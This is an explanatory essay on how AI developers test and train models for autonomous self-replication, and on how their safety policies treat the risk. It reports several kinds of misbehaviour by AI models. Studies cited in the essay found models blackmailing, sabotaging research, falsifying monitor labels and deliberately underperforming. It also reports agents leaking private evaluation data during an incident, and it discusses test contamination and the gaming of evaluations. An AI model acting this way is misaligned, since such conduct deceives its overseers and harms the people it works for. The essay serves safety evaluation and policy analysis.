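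The AI Security Institute found no sign of models planning to underperform without being asked to, but newer research looks at harder cases. *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks* (2026), on Anthropic's alignment blog, presents a way to test whether training can counter a scheming model that underperforms at alignment research, where it is hard to say how good the work should have been. Most replication steps are easier to judge, because a developer can demonstrate a correct installation and a program can confirm that it works.

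Fine-tuning may teach a skill as well as reveal one, so a higher score afterward doesn't prove that the model had a hidden ability. The distinction hardly matters for judging the risk from stolen or published weights, because an attacker could fine-tune the model too.

### What the copy costs

If a developer trains a copy of its model on replication tests and the training works, it ends up with a model that can replicate autonomously, which is the outcome it was worried about. Anyone who steals the copy's weights gets this skill without having to build the training environments. The copy also needs access to chips and a command line during training, and these are much of what a model needs to replicate.

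Measuring a model's full ability can also mean relaxing the usual protections, as OpenAI did in the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company quarantined the weights of the research model mainly responsible.

Containing a dangerous copy is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the controls the company introduced after the incident, including stronger isolation for any job that runs model-written code. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests. At that rate, a training run of 500 groups of sixteen attempts would need 4,000 to 8,000 machine-hours, not counting monitoring.

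The result also depends on how hard the developer tries. If a trained copy fails a task 200 times out of 200, its true success rate is probably below 1.5%. But that limit applies only to this copy, and one with more training or better data might do far better. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. A developer may prefer not to try hard, since a high score could delay a release. Letting outside evaluators do some of the fine-tuning would help.

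Whoever trains a model on these tests should also hold some tasks back for the final test. A copy of the model trained on the exact tasks in the final test may pass because it has memorised where a file is. With *RepliBench*, for example, a developer could train on ten of the twenty task families and report scores on the other ten.

### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training is meant to change what a model tends to do, and a developer might naturally train on cases that look like the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe what happened when Anthropic tried this. Their tests put Claude in invented dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. They then trained it on various sets of examples in which the assistant behaved well:

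| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better explanations of the choice | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations very similar to the tests reduced misbehaviour surprisingly little. Examples that explained why the assistant was declining reduced it much more. But training on cases like the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

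The advice examples looked very different from the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and Claude only had to discuss it. Training on them matched the best test result with about 1/28 of the text, and the resulting model did best on an older version of Anthropic's audit.

Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments. A follow-up on Anthropic's blog covered new scenarios, in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for AI monitors.

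A developer could make the same mistake with replication by training a model on hundreds of prompts like Palisade's until it refused them all, then citing the refusals as evidence that the model wouldn't copy itself. The developer would probably do better to train on different situations, such as advising a user whose agent has started servers that nobody approved, and save the replication prompts for testing.

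Because refusals also lower scores on tests of ability, a developer needs to measure ability on a version that rarely refuses.

### Keeping the tests out

A common way to keep a test out of training data is a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that the test's author puts in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and drop any document that contains it. They can also detect leaks by checking whether a model can reproduce the string without looking it up. If it can, it has almost certainly seen the string in training, because a string of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

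That doesn't prove the model was trained on the test, because its training data may have included an article that quoted the string. More seriously, copies of a test often lack the string, because people who translate a task, discuss it on a forum or publish a solution may leave it out. A canary string also doesn't help if a developer doesn't search for it, or deliberately turns the test into a training environment.

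Even a description of a test can compromise it if the description ends up in a model's training data. For this reason, Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on older models, which Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail scenarios.

Evaluators can also keep their tasks private, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check the tasks' quality. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the tasks there. Private files can leak, too. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset during the July incident. And an agent with internet access can look up answers during a test, however carefully the developer filtered its training data.

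A private test can lose its value even if nobody trains on it or leaks it. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each of which can complete a replication task half the time. It tests each version ten times and releases the one with the lowest score. On average, that score will be about 21%, although the model's true success rate is 50%, because the developer chose the version that happened to fail most often. A fresh set of runs on that version would correct this.

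Developers lose very little by keeping the test files out of training. Excluding all similar tasks would remove much of the infrastructure work customers want, and agents would still learn many of the same skills from ordinary coding tasks.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), another study on Anthropic's blog, explores a compromise in which developers isolate dual-use knowledge in particular modules of a model that they can switch on or off. Like filtering, this would probably work better for biology than for server administration.

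Keeping a broad range of tasks out of training may also leave the developer knowing less about the risk. A model that has never practised a kind of task might fail it only because it lacks a few examples, which an attacker could supply, and the developer might mistake that failure for a lasting limit.

A developer could test how much protection exclusion gives by training a copy of the model on the excluded tasks and counting how many examples it needs to learn them. If 50 demonstrations raise its success rate from 0% to 60%, excluding the tasks would barely delay a capable attacker.

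### What the developers' policies require

Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* claims that Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed their rules on replication at almost the same time as Palisade's scores rose. The companies' documents support only part of this claim.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024, the company replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would prompt more testing and faster preparation of the stricter safeguards, but would not automatically require them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version dated 8 July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for replication.

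Anthropic removed the automatic trigger about seven months before it released Claude Opus 4, the model that scored 6% in the "6% to 81%" comparison, so the removal came before the improvement that Live in the Future describes. Live in the Future dates the removal to February 2026, although it also mentions the earlier change to a checkpoint.

Anthropic explains that it chose the original threshold while still working out the threats, and later concluded that replication at that level didn't require the stricter safeguards. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic found the change unsettling and felt the company hadn't explained it. Anthropic's reason is a better argument for raising the threshold than for removing it.

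OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025 split up the earlier Model Autonomy category. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, in which high scores require safeguards. Replication became a Research Category, which OpenAI studies without setting scores that trigger safeguards. To qualify for tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said its account of how replication would cause harm wasn't mature enough yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that defending only against moves you can describe in detail is bound to fail, especially with autonomous replication.

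This was a downgrade, but Live in the Future overstates it by saying that neither company has a safety trigger. OpenAI's replication category excludes cases that depend on a capability it already tracks, so an agent that spread by breaking into well-defended computers could trigger the cybersecurity safeguards instead. In August 2026, OpenAI applied its strictest research controls to its Astra models because of their possible hacking ability. It also said it would revise the framework.

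Some components of replication also appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its highest tier for loss of control includes the example of a model that can acquire resources despite active countermeasures. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

Google DeepMind has made a similar change. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, a summary of the company's May 2024 policy, lists autonomy as a separate risk domain. A model met the threshold if it could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* summarises the February 2025 version as covering misuse and deceptive alignment.

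In September 2025, Google DeepMind added measures for models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, covers misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. It also adds lower thresholds meant to catch less extreme risks sooner.

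OpenAI has fairly demanding rules for eliciting a model's abilities when it tests for tracked risks. It tests a version that almost never refuses, uses the best available scaffolds, and fine-tunes the model if it plans to release the weights. If a model may be deliberately underperforming, OpenAI either finds a method that overcomes this or assumes a cautiously high level of ability. It treats any single result as a lower bound. But replication isn't a tracked risk, so these rules don't require OpenAI to test for it this way.

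Anthropic's original policy specified 1% of computing power for elicitation. In 2024, the company replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from attackers. The July 2026 version says Anthropic can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Neither company commits in its policy to training a copy of a closed model on replication tasks before releasing the model.

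For such a model, the most sensible combination is to keep the test files out of the released version's training, teach that version restraint using cases unlike the tests, and train a well-guarded copy on replication tasks.

| Practice | Benefit | Cost | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the released model on the tests | Slightly better infrastructure skills | Teaches dangerous steps and spoils the tests | Hard to justify, since ordinary tasks teach the useful skills |
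| Train a separate copy | Shows what fine-tuning could bring out, including hidden skills | Creates a dangerous model, and weak effort gives false comfort | Guarded weights, isolated machines, unseen test tasks and outside evaluators |
| Train the released model to refuse | Less harmful behaviour in normal use | Can hide problems from the test, and doesn't remove the ability | Varied training cases unlike the tests, and separate audits |
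| Exclude the tests and similar tasks | Keeps the tests informative and may delay the skill | Cheap for test files, but broad exclusion makes the model less useful | Always exclude test files; exclude more only if a trained copy shows that it helps |
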